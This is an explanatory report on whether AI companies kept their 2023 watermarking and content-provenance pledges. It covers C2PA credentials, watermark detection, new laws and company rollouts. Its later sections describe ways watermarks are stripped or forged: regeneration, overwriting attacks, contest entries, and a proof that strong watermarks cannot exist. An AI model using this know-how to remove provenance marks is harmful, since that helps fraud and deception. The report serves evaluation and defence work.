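# Have AI companies' voluntary watermarking and content provenance commitments delivered?

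## What the companies promised, and how watermarks and content credentials work

Generative AI systems can produce pictures, voices and video that many people mistake for real photographs and recordings. Companies can mark this content when their systems make it, so that people can later find out where it came from. In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to do this, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. This promise is the fifth of eight voluntary commitments on AI, and the others cover matters such as security testing and the protection of unreleased models.

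The promise relies on two techniques. Provenance data records where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, and is usually stored in the same file as the content. A watermark is a signal in the content itself that people normally can't perceive but a matching detector program can read. Either technique can fail at several points. A company may never add the provenance data or watermark, or either may be lost when the content is cropped or uploaded. If it survives, it may still be useless because nobody outside the company can check for it. Even where a check is possible, it may not help someone who scrolls past the picture. These failures have to be judged separately because a company can do well on one point and badly on another.

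### The wording of the fifth commitment

The White House published the full text of the commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which accompanied its July 2023 announcement. In it, the companies promise to build and deploy mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A paragraph under that promise lists more specific duties.

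The main part of the promise is the marking itself. The words "or both" let each company choose its technique, which matters because provenance data and watermarks break under different conditions. The text doesn't define "robust", list the edits a mark should withstand, or set a test for it. A company whose signed record is lost in a screenshot and a company whose watermark survives heavy compression could both say they had kept this part of the promise, though the first would be using "robust" loosely.

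Each company also promised to develop "tools or APIs" (an API is an interface through which other programs can send requests) to determine whether its own system made a particular item. The wording does not require a company to recognise other companies' output or to open its tool to the public. But the heading refers to enabling users to understand whether content is AI-generated, so a company that kept its detector in-house would meet the requirement to develop a tool without serving the purpose stated in the heading.

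The mark should identify the service or model that created the content, but it need not identify the user. The companies also agreed to work with one another and with standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a technical framework for distinguishing AI content from content that users make. The text exempts content that people can readily distinguish from reality and content designed to be recognisable as AI, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

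### Which content, which systems, which companies

The commitment covers audio and visual content but not text, so a chatbot company that left its text unmarked in 2024 did not break it. Some press reports at the time got this wrong. DW's *AI* (2023) said that the companies would watermark "text, images, audio and videos", although it also quoted a White House official who said that the measure applied to audio and visual content. The September fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), could also mislead readers because it refers simply to "content", but the commitment that those eight companies signed has the same audio-and-visual limit as the first.

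A second limit is that the July commitments, where they mention particular models, apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House defined that frontier as the language models GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, and OpenAI's 2022 image generator DALL-E 2, so everything already on the market was excluded. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that later systems no stronger than GPT-4 would also be excluded, and that narrow systems probably would be too (CNAS, 2023). This gap is awkward for the watermarking commitment because a program that only clones voices is very narrow, yet voice cloning is an obvious tool for the fraud and deception that the White House said the marks would reduce.

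The White House changed the scope when the second group signed. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), defines the scope relative to the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". The wording of the fifth commitment stayed the same. The change makes sense for a company such as Cohere, whose language models trailed GPT-4. Under the July wording, it might have gone years without releasing anything in scope, but under the September wording, its next flagship counts. Cheaper or smaller models released alongside the flagship are still out of scope, as are old image generators that stay on sale.

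Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Adobe and Stability AI sell image generators, while Palantir is known for data-analysis software and Scale AI for preparing training data. A company with no public image or audio generator has very little to mark. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues criticise the White House for addressing one text to companies with such different businesses.

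The commitments are even looser about timing. The duty to mark covers only systems that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed", and the commitments set no deadline for developing it. Read literally, this means a company that never finishes its watermarking system never has to mark anything. Companies also have no duty to report their progress. The sixth commitment requires public reports on new models, but these cover capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any mechanism to monitor implementation, or to inform the public about it, a key design flaw. The law firm Proskauer's *Busy Week in AI* (2023) noted that the commitments contain no enforcement mechanism, though the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might pursue a company that falsely claimed to comply.

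### Content Credentials: a signed record in the file

The best-known provenance system is the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. The signed record that the standard attaches to a file is called Content Credentials.

An image generator that uses C2PA writes a set of short statements, called assertions, about a picture before delivering the file. These can record that an AI model created the picture and which product was used. The program then computes a hash of the picture's data, which is a short string of digits derived by a fixed formula. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second picture with the same one. The program puts the hashes of the picture and all the assertions into a single statement, the claim, and signs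 it with the company's private cryptographic key. The complete record, called the manifest, is stored inside the image file with a certificate that names the signer. If someone later opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, that program can add its own manifest that refers back to the first, so the file builds up a history.

A reader program checks the record by recomputing the hashes. A mismatch means that the picture or the record changed after signing. The program then tests the signature with the signer's public key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the record tamper-evident, meaning that changes are possible but detectable.

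The last check is on the signer. Anyone can generate a key and sign a file with it, so a signature is useful only if the reader has reason to believe that the key belongs to, say, OpenAI. C2PA (2025) handles this with the kind of certificate that browsers use to recognise secure websites. A certificate authority vouches for the signer, a higher authority may vouch for that one, and the reader accepts the signature if the chain ends at an authority on its trusted list. The C2PA Trust List, a document separate from the specification, determines who is trusted, according to imgkey's *C2PA overview*, a page on an anonymous technical site.

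When all these checks succeed, the reader knows that a particular signer made these statements and that the file has not changed since. The checks can also succeed when the statements are false, because a trusted signer can be mistaken or its software can sign something it should not have.

The system's weakness is that its record, the manifest, is stored in the file and not in the picture itself, so it can be lost without any bad intent. A screenshot copies the pixels on a display into a new file but doesn't copy the manifest. A website that shrinks and recompresses an upload also writes a new file, and the manifest is lost unless the site's operator has taken care to carry it over. Copying the old manifest would not be enough, because the new data no longer match the old hash. The site would have to sign a new manifest describing what it did.

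A lost credential also leaves no trace, unlike an altered one, which triggers a warning. Since nearly all pictures on the internet lack credentials, the absence of one is no evidence that a photograph is real. The standard partly addresses this with soft bindings, which imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* describes as watermarks or perceptual fingerprints that survive moderate changes to the image. If an online database holds a copy of the manifest, a reader can use the watermark to find it for as long as the watermark survives.

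### Watermarks in pixels and sound

A media watermark needs two programs, an encoder and a detector. The encoder slightly alters a picture or recording, spreading a pattern over many pixels or moments of sound so that no single change stands out. The detector looks for that pattern. In many modern systems, both are neural networks that developers train together. They penalise the encoder for changes that a person might notice, and both networks whenever the detector misreads the mark. During training, they also blur, crop and compress the encoder's output before passing it to the detector, which pushes the encoder towards patterns that survive these changes.

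The encoder can add the pattern to finished content, or the developer can build the marking into the generation process so that pictures come out of the model already marked. The first method suits a company that marks content from several products. The second is harder to skip, at least while the company runs the model on its own machines.

The detector computes a score for how strongly the content resembles marked content, and it reports a detection when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the mark consists of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the detector extracts 48 bits from any picture and counts how many match the company's pattern. In an unmarked picture, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, independently of the others. The probability that at least *t* bits match is then the sum of C(48, *k*) / 2^48 for *k* from *t* to 48, where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways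 to choose *k* bits out of 48. With a threshold of 41 matching bits, the detector would wrongly report about one in 3.2 million unmarked pictures as marked. This share is called the false positive rate.

Now suppose that a crop and two rounds of compression have damaged a genuine mark so that only 38 bits still agree. With the threshold at 41, the detector misses it. Lowering the threshold to 36 would catch it, but would also raise the false positive rate to about one in 2,800. A platform that handles 100 million unmarked pictures a day would then get roughly 36,000 false alarms daily instead of about 30. Real detectors are more complicated, and their errors don't follow coin-toss odds as neatly, but every operator faces this trade-off. A claim that a watermark "survives" some edit therefore means little without the false positive rate used in the test.

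A watermark can hold far less information than a manifest. Forty-eight bits can identify a product or point to a database entry, but they cannot hold an editing history. The watermark's advantage is that it stays with the pixels, even in a screenshot, though this only helps if the detector can still read it afterwards.

A detector also reads only the mark it was built for. Google's detector can't identify AI-generated pictures that lack Google's mark, so a negative result, like a missing credential, doesn't show that a human made the picture. A journalist with a suspicious image may have to try several companies' tools. Making the tools public helps that journalist, but it also helps attackers, who can alter a marked picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. They can also forge a mark by altering an authentic photograph until the detector reports one, which can discredit the photograph.

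Text can carry a watermark too, as a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words.

### The law that was to take over

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not say in which jurisdiction. The European Union has since acted most fully. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine for a violation is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or, for small firms, whichever is lower.

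The Act became law in 2024, two years before this duty began, so for much of the pledge's life the companies knew that marking would become compulsory in one of their largest markets. A company that introduced a watermark in 2025 may have been preparing for that requirement as much as keeping its promise to the White House.

Article 50 closes several gaps in the pledge. It covers text and does not exempt models below the frontier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its output without making a means of detection available does not comply. The guidelines, which are not binding, also define "robust", which was undefined in 2023. A solution should identify the provider's content after common alterations and under deliberate attack. The Act requires this only as far as is technically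 feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. As under the pledge, the mark concerns how the content was made, not who made it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not require marks on source code, very short outputs or routine edits such as spelling corrections. Systems that translate text are exempt, but systems that summarise it are not. Content from before August 2026 can stay unmarked. The gap with the largest practical effect is that Article 50 does not bind online platforms when they only distribute other people's content. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks, but signed records tend to disappear during upload. A separate rule requires organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes to label them visibly. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a private person who makes a deepfake and posts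 it on social media without earning from it has no such duty.

Companies can find the technical detail in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which six independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary and offers what the Commission calls a "streamlined way" to show compliance. The 2023 commitments let companies use watermarks, provenance data "or both". The code calls for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, on the premise that no single technique is enough in most cases. It does not name C2PA in that requirement, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria for the signed metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for text passages longer than 200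 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Signatories must offer their detectors free of charge, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. They may limit plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, on the grounds that weak results could mislead the public. By 2 February 2027, they must also have a way for their detection systems to work together, such as a readable marker in the content that points to the right detector. Robustness tests must cover screenshots, recompression, cropping, and printing and scanning. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company uses its own, subject to review by the authorities.

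By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories to the part for AI providers include Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten companies that made the 2023 commitments are not listed as signatories. If Article 50 applies to them, they must still comply and show their compliance by other means.

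China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that might confuse the public, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules cover text, images, audio and video. Platforms must also check for the hidden label and tell users what they find, which the European rules only encourage.

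President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed federal agencies to address the risks of synthetic content, and by July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent the White House a report on techniques for reducing them. The order placed no general requirement on companies to mark what their systems produce. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues observe that this did not undo the companies' own commitments.

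California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 goes further. It requires providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. Text is again left out. The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but an October 2025 amendment postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The amendment also extends the law to large online platforms from 2027 and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

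## What the companies released, and what audits found

### Images, video and audio

Google began marking pictures with SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, in August 2023, about five weeks after it signed the commitments. Google now adds the watermark to output from Gemini, Imagen, the video generator Veo and the music generator Lyria. In May 2026, Google's own count of marked content was just over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). By October 2026, its count had risen to more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Close to half of the marked images and videos therefore date from less than five months of 2026.

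Detection tools came much later than the marks. Google gave an early version of its detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers in May 2025. The Gemini app later let its users check files too, with video added in December 2025. A free public website opened on 7 October 2026, more than three years after the first marked pictures. Visitors must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and Google limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks. The ban makes it harder for an attacker to test thousands of altered copies, but it also stops a newsroom from screening a large archive.

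People now run about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. Based on its two published totals, Google was marking roughly 570 million images and videos a day over the summer of 2026, so people check only a tiny fraction of what it marks. Even when the detector finds a watermark, it can't distinguish an AI-generated picture from a photograph retouched with AI.

Google has persuaded other companies to use its watermark. The public detector also recognises media from OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says that Apple will follow "soon". A journalist can now use one tool to check a suspicious picture for the watermark used by these four companies. This is real progress on the pledge to work with industry peers, though it leaves several companies dependent on Google's technology.

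OpenAI began in 2024 by attaching signed records called Content Credentials to pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator, and later added them to output from its successor ImageGen and the video generator Sora, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone with a C2PA reader could inspect these records if they were still in the file. OpenAI also put visible watermarks on Sora videos and an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model.

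OpenAI added SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 and opened a public checker for images the same day. On 31 July it added SynthID to supported audio, extended the checker to audio, and let other developers build the check into their own software. The checker looks for both the watermark and the signed record. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI explains on a help page that the file may predate the marks or come from a product that doesn't add them, or someone may have edited them out.

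Meta has built its own system. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) noted that Meta said it combined visible marks, metadata and an invisible watermark, but did not share the model needed to detect the watermark, so outsiders could not verify that it was there. In the summer of 2026 Meta released a public scanner for Content Seal, the watermark in pictures from its new Muse Image generator. Meta does not use SynthID, as the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, pointed out in a guide to detection tools, so Google's site does not cover Meta's pictures.

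Microsoft announced Content Credentials for its Bing Image Creator in May 2023, two months before the White House pledge. Amazon's Titan Image Generator has added an invisible watermark by default since its preview in November 2023.

### Text

The pledge did not cover text, so for three years the companies were free to decide whether to watermark it. In August 2024, press reports revealed that OpenAI had developed a text watermark for ChatGPT and was withholding it.

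Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quoted the part of the story that seemed to explain why OpenAI had not released its text detector. A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69% said that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and just under 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text and a competitor did not. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported that the company was also concerned that the mark might hurt people with harmless reasons to use the model, including non-English speakers.

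Willison concluded that a company that watermarks alone loses customers and stops very little cheating, because someone determined to cheat can switch to a model that doesn't watermark. The survey is weak evidence for the size of that loss, since people often say they will leave a product and then stay. But it is plausible that companies have an incentive not to watermark alone, and a joint commitment could have eased that problem if the White House text had covered chatbots.

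Despite the risk, Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark in a live trial in which some Gemini users received watermarked answers, and published the method in *Nature* in 2024. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Google has since built the watermark into Gemini and released the code for others to use, according to InfoQ (2026). The trial addresses the worry that a watermark makes the writing worse, but not OpenAI's worry that users who know about the watermark would rather not have it. Google's public detector accepts image, video and audio files but not text.

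Anthropic adopted text marking in August 2026, eight days after the EU duty began. It first announced this in a help-desk article, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) covered the next day. Four days after the help-desk article, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explained the company's reasons and method.

The method is a version of SynthID-Text. A language model often has several suitable next words and normally uses a random number to choose among them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number instead. The text still reads as it would have, but someone with the key can test whether the sequence of word choices fits it. The watermark can't be added where only one word is suitable, as in a sum or most computer code.

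Anthropic applies the mark worldwide. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page it keeps up to date, lists 19 supported models, including many released before August 2026. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much the model varies its word choice. Image files Claude produces carry Content Credentials, which anyone can check with a free tool. The text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own output.

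OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, two years after the reports about the one it had withheld. It planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex for users in the EU "over the coming weeks" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on in any country, but few have an obvious reason to do so unless a law requires it. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. OpenAI kept it off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Fear of false accusations had also come up in the company's 2023 survey.

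| Mark | Introduced | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: SynthID on images, video and audio | From August 2023, starting with images | Journalists and researchers from May 2025, then Gemini app users; anyone with an account from October 2026 |
| Google: SynthID on Gemini text | 2024 | Not covered by the public detector |
| OpenAI: Content Credentials on images | 2024 | Anyone with a C2PA reader |
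| OpenAI: SynthID on images and audio | May 2026 and July 2026 | Anyone |
| OpenAI: textGrain on text | Announced October 2026; default only in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Anthropic: watermark on text | Announced August 2026; worldwide | Eligible organisations |
| Anthropic: Content Credentials on files | Announced August 2026 | Anyone |
| Meta: Content Seal on Muse Image pictures | 2026 | Anyone, since summer 2026 |

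### What the audits measured

The companies did very well when judged by their own publications. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on all eight commitments, using what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of which concern watermarking and provenance: marks on audio, marks on visual content, a tool for recognising the company's own output, and work with other companies and standards bodies on a technical framework. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

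Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and provenance, the highest of the eight commitments. Fourteen companies scored 100%, Apple scored zero, and the published average implies that Stability AI met three of the four indicators. Across all eight commitments, companies averaged 54% according to the paper's abstract and 53.3% according to its results section.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of that success comes from companies that had nothing to mark. Only eight of the sixteen companies made audio or visual models. The other eight passed automatically and account for eight of the fourteen perfect scores, so Palantir has the same 100% as Google. The companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

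Even the 84% score is little evidence that the public could use the marks. Google, Meta and OpenAI all had full scores for the end of 2024, when Google had not yet given journalists its detector, Meta was not sharing the means to read its watermark, and OpenAI would not release a public checker for more than a year. Those scores are consistent with the pledge, which did not require public tools. The researchers also relied on companies' documents and did not test pictures, so a company would lose points if it marked content without saying so and could gain them by describing its marks generously.

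*MIT Technology Review* also relied on companies' answers for an earlier check, on the pledge's first anniversary. It wrote to the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found evidence of progress on watermarking but much less on matters such as information sharing.

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking and only four (8%) adequately labelled deepfakes. They published their detection software so that others could repeat the work.

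The 38% is consistent with the 84% because most companies that offer image generators never signed the White House commitments, and many apps run on models that another firm built. A promise by sixteen companies could not bind the rest of the market. The 8% needs more caution because Rijsbosch and colleagues read the EU's labelling rule as requiring a visible notice inside the image itself, so they did not count a notice beside the image on the generator's website. The rule was also not yet in force, and they say they were not testing compliance. Their figures are best read as a baseline from before the law applied.

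They also explain why so many providers held back. Customers often want pictures that show no sign of AI, and a provider that marks its output may lose them to one that doesn't. Large developers, however, have reasons to favour marking. Models can get worse when they train on AI-generated material, so a company that collects training data from the internet benefits from being able to recognise and exclude it.

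In July 2026 Reuters reporters made 40 pictures with Muse Image and ran them through Meta's new detection tool, which recognised every one. When they cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, the tool missed 22 of the 40 (55%), although Meta had said on its website that the tool could identify cropped images. Meta replied, according to GDN Online, that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 70%. Any rate in that range is poor, because cropping is one of the most common edits people make before posting a picture.

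Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that in a test by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Google's SynthID check appeared to repeat its result for the first file in a chat after the tester uploaded a different one. A fault like this can give users the wrong answer even when the watermark is intact and the detector is accurate.

### Which steps the law explains

Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report what they had done differently because of the pledge. Without such reports, the best available evidence of why companies acted is when they acted and how they explained it.

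The companies took the first group of steps before the AI Act became law in August 2024. Google and Amazon both released image watermarks within months of the July 2023 pledge, which may well have hastened them. But not everything in this period resulted from the pledge. Microsoft had announced its credentials before it signed, and Google must have been working on SynthID for some time before August 2023. OpenAI introduced its first Content Credentials in early 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the Act and while many countries were preparing for elections.

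At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including all six discussed here, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Among other things, they agreed to work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. This pledge overlaps so heavily with the White House commitment that a company's work in 2024 could count towards either.

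The cause of the 2026 text watermarks is much clearer. Anthropic writes that it is watermarking text "to comply with the EU AI Act", and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents textGrain as a response to the same law. The watermarks' regional coverage supports these explanations. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only where the law requires it. Anthropic marks text everywhere, but says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and is still evaluating other approaches, so its coverage could shrink. Google's text watermark is the exception, since it came two years before the duty applied and no pledge required it.

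It is less clear whether the image and audio steps of 2026 were voluntary or a response to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI described its adoption of SynthID in May as the next stage of work begun in 2024, and its later updates to that announcement mention the Act only in connection with text. But the audio watermark came out on 31 July, two days before the EU duty began. On the same day, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) told European readers that the company had strengthened its approach to provenance "in line with the EU framework". In June, OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) had backed the EU's code of practice while stressing the company's "years of provenance work".

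It is also hard to credit the public detectors to the 2023 pledge. OpenAI, Meta and Google opened theirs to everyone within five months of one another in 2026, and had released none under the pledge in the years before. They would have had to build something like these detectors in 2026 even without the pledge. The EU's code of practice tells signatories to offer free detectors, California's law requires large providers to do so, and Indicator notes that Meta will need its tool under both sets of rules. Google's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), presented the new site as a way to help people identify AI content, which may also be a sincere aim.

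## Experiments on whether the marks survive

A public detector is useful only if the watermark is still there when someone checks. A watermark has to withstand different things depending on who is changing the content and why. Someone who crops a picture for a post isn't trying to remove the watermark, but a fraudster may work hard to remove it, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph would want to add one.

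### Ordinary edits to pictures

Google reports strong results for its own watermark. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of edit, including colour changes, geometric changes, noise and combinations of edits. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found the mark in 99.98% of edited pictures when edit strength varied at random, and in 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The runner-up, an open method from Meta, scored 90.62% and 83.37%.

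Google chose the edits and their strengths, and it tested a different version from the one in its products. A false positive rate of 0.1% is also too high for a large platform that checks every upload. Still, a favourable choice of edits probably doesn't explain all of the large lead over the other methods.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of attack, from simple edits to purpose-built removal tools. Many of the newer watermarks withstood moderate compression, blur, changes in brightness and small crops. But many otherwise strong ones failed when the picture was rotated by anything other than a right angle, because the detector could no longer line up the pattern. Cropping was also among the most destructive edits. This fits the Reuters test of Meta's scanner. The weakness may be avoidable, since SynthID-O still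 scored 99.97% on the most severe spatial edits in Google's test.

### Deliberate removal

Google's watermark did much worse when researchers deliberately tried to remove it. *MarkNull* (2026) tested nine removal methods on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. Eight removed the mark from every picture, according to the check in Google's Gemini app, and the ninth failed on all 20. Some of the eight badly damaged the pictures, but the best scored 3.87 on the researchers' combined measure of quality, close to the failed method's 4.07.

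With a sample of only 20 pictures, a method that succeeds on all of them could have a true success rate as low as about 85%. The Gemini app is also an imperfect detector, as the Lead Stories test suggested. But Gemini kept finding the mark after the one unsuccessful method, so a general fault in the app is unlikely to explain why the other methods appeared to work.

One successful removal method took half a second per picture on a data-centre chip, and another took more than 700 seconds. The two methods the researchers developed themselves need no access to the detector, so Google's ban on automated bulk checks does not hinder them.

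Part of the problem may be that Google adds SynthID to finished pictures, which lets it use one watermark for any generator. Abud and colleagues found that watermarks of this type are especially vulnerable to regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture and leaves little of the original signal. Watermarks that developers build into the generation process held up much better, and Abud and colleagues recommend them wherever they are practical. That is good advice, but it doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive. *MarkNull* reports defeating several watermarks, including Gaussian Shading, one of the two built-in watermarks that did best against regeneration in Abud and colleagues' tests. The detector recovered only 42% of Gaussian Shading's bits correctly, when guessing would give about 50%.

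A public contest produced similar results. At NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, entrants tried to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. They could check their progress on the leaderboard only five times a day in each track. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the entry that won both tracks. Even the entry that came fifth of 65, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed the marks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. It targeted StegaStamp, which was the most robust of the 26 watermarks for finished pictures in Abud and colleagues' comparison.

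For video, *MarkNull* tested two watermarks from the academic literature on short, low-resolution clips. Simpler attacks left at least 97% of one watermark's bits intact, but after the paper's own attack, the bits recovered from either watermark were roughly as accurate as guesses. The paper did not test the video watermarks of Google or any other signatory.

### Whether any watermark can resist a determined attacker

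Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that the problem behind these failures goes deeper than the design of current watermarks. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good a response to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a long series of such changes can lead to almost any other good response. A detector with few false positives can count only a small share of possible good responses as marked, so an attacker who makes enough changes will almost certainly reach a good response that is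 unmarked. Keeping the key secret offers no protection, because the attacker never needs it. The attacker's tools can also be weaker than the model that wrote the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks. The detector's scores, measured in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7. The final scores were all below the 1.645 needed for detection at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the originals only slightly.

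Both assumptions are plausible for text, and they become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. If a prompt has only one good answer, random changes can't produce another, but such an answer has no room for a watermark either. A more serious limitation is that the attacker's final version is as good as the original but may not mean the same thing. This may not matter to a student who is happy with any essay that earns the same grade. A propagandist who needs one particular fake picture can change less of it, although the removal tests on images suggest that they can still change enough to remove the watermark.

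Defenders of watermarking usually reply that a watermark can be useful without being unbreakable. Zhang and colleagues accept this, saying that weaker marks can help keep AI output out of training data and make cheating or disinformation take more effort. Gowal and colleagues also say that perfect security is impossible, and that they tried to make the most important attacks difficult and resource-intensive. This is a good argument for marking the large amount of content that people share without trying to hide its origin, but a weaker one for marking content to prevent fraud and deception, which was the White House's stated reason for the marks. Half a second of computing is negligible to a fraudster, and one person can write a removal tool that thousands of others use.

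### Audio

The companies have published less evidence about audio. Google DeepMind says its audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but its description gives no detection rates. OpenAI warns that its checker may miss clips that are too short or significantly modified.

Those limits matter for cloned voices, because a fraudster who imitates a relative on the telephone may need only a few sentences, and the phone network compresses the sound. The victim also has nothing to check unless someone recorded the call. An audio watermark is more likely to help with a fake speech that circulates online, because a journalist can get a longer recording and check it.

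### How a text watermark works

Text has less room for a hidden signal than an image does. A program can change thousands of pixels without a viewer noticing, but any change to a word produces a different word. A text watermark therefore hides the signal in the model's random choices between suitable words, as Claude's does.

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a well-known scheme that Anthropic names as the origin of the family Claude's watermark belongs to. At each step, a language model gives every candidate for the next token a probability *p*. A formula uses a secret key and the preceding tokens, for example the last four, to assign each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*).

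Suppose the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.6 and "snow" 0.4, and their numbers are 0.70 and 0.90. Then "rain" gets 0.70^(1/0.6), or about 0.55, and "snow" gets 0.90^(1/0.4), or about 0.77, so the model writes "snow" although "rain" was more likely.

Over many random keys, however, "rain" would still win 60% of the time. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*) also has the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*. When *r* is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*. The chance that a particular event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is *p* because the probabilities add up to 1. The watermark therefore leaves the probability of each token unchanged.

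The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recomputes *r* for every token in a passage and adds up −ln(1−*r*). In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, the sum is larger because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*. "Snow" in the example contributes about 2.3. The increase is greater when the model had several plausible tokens to choose from. A token chosen from two equally likely candidates contributes 1.5 on average, while a token with no alternative contributes 1, the same as in unmarked text.

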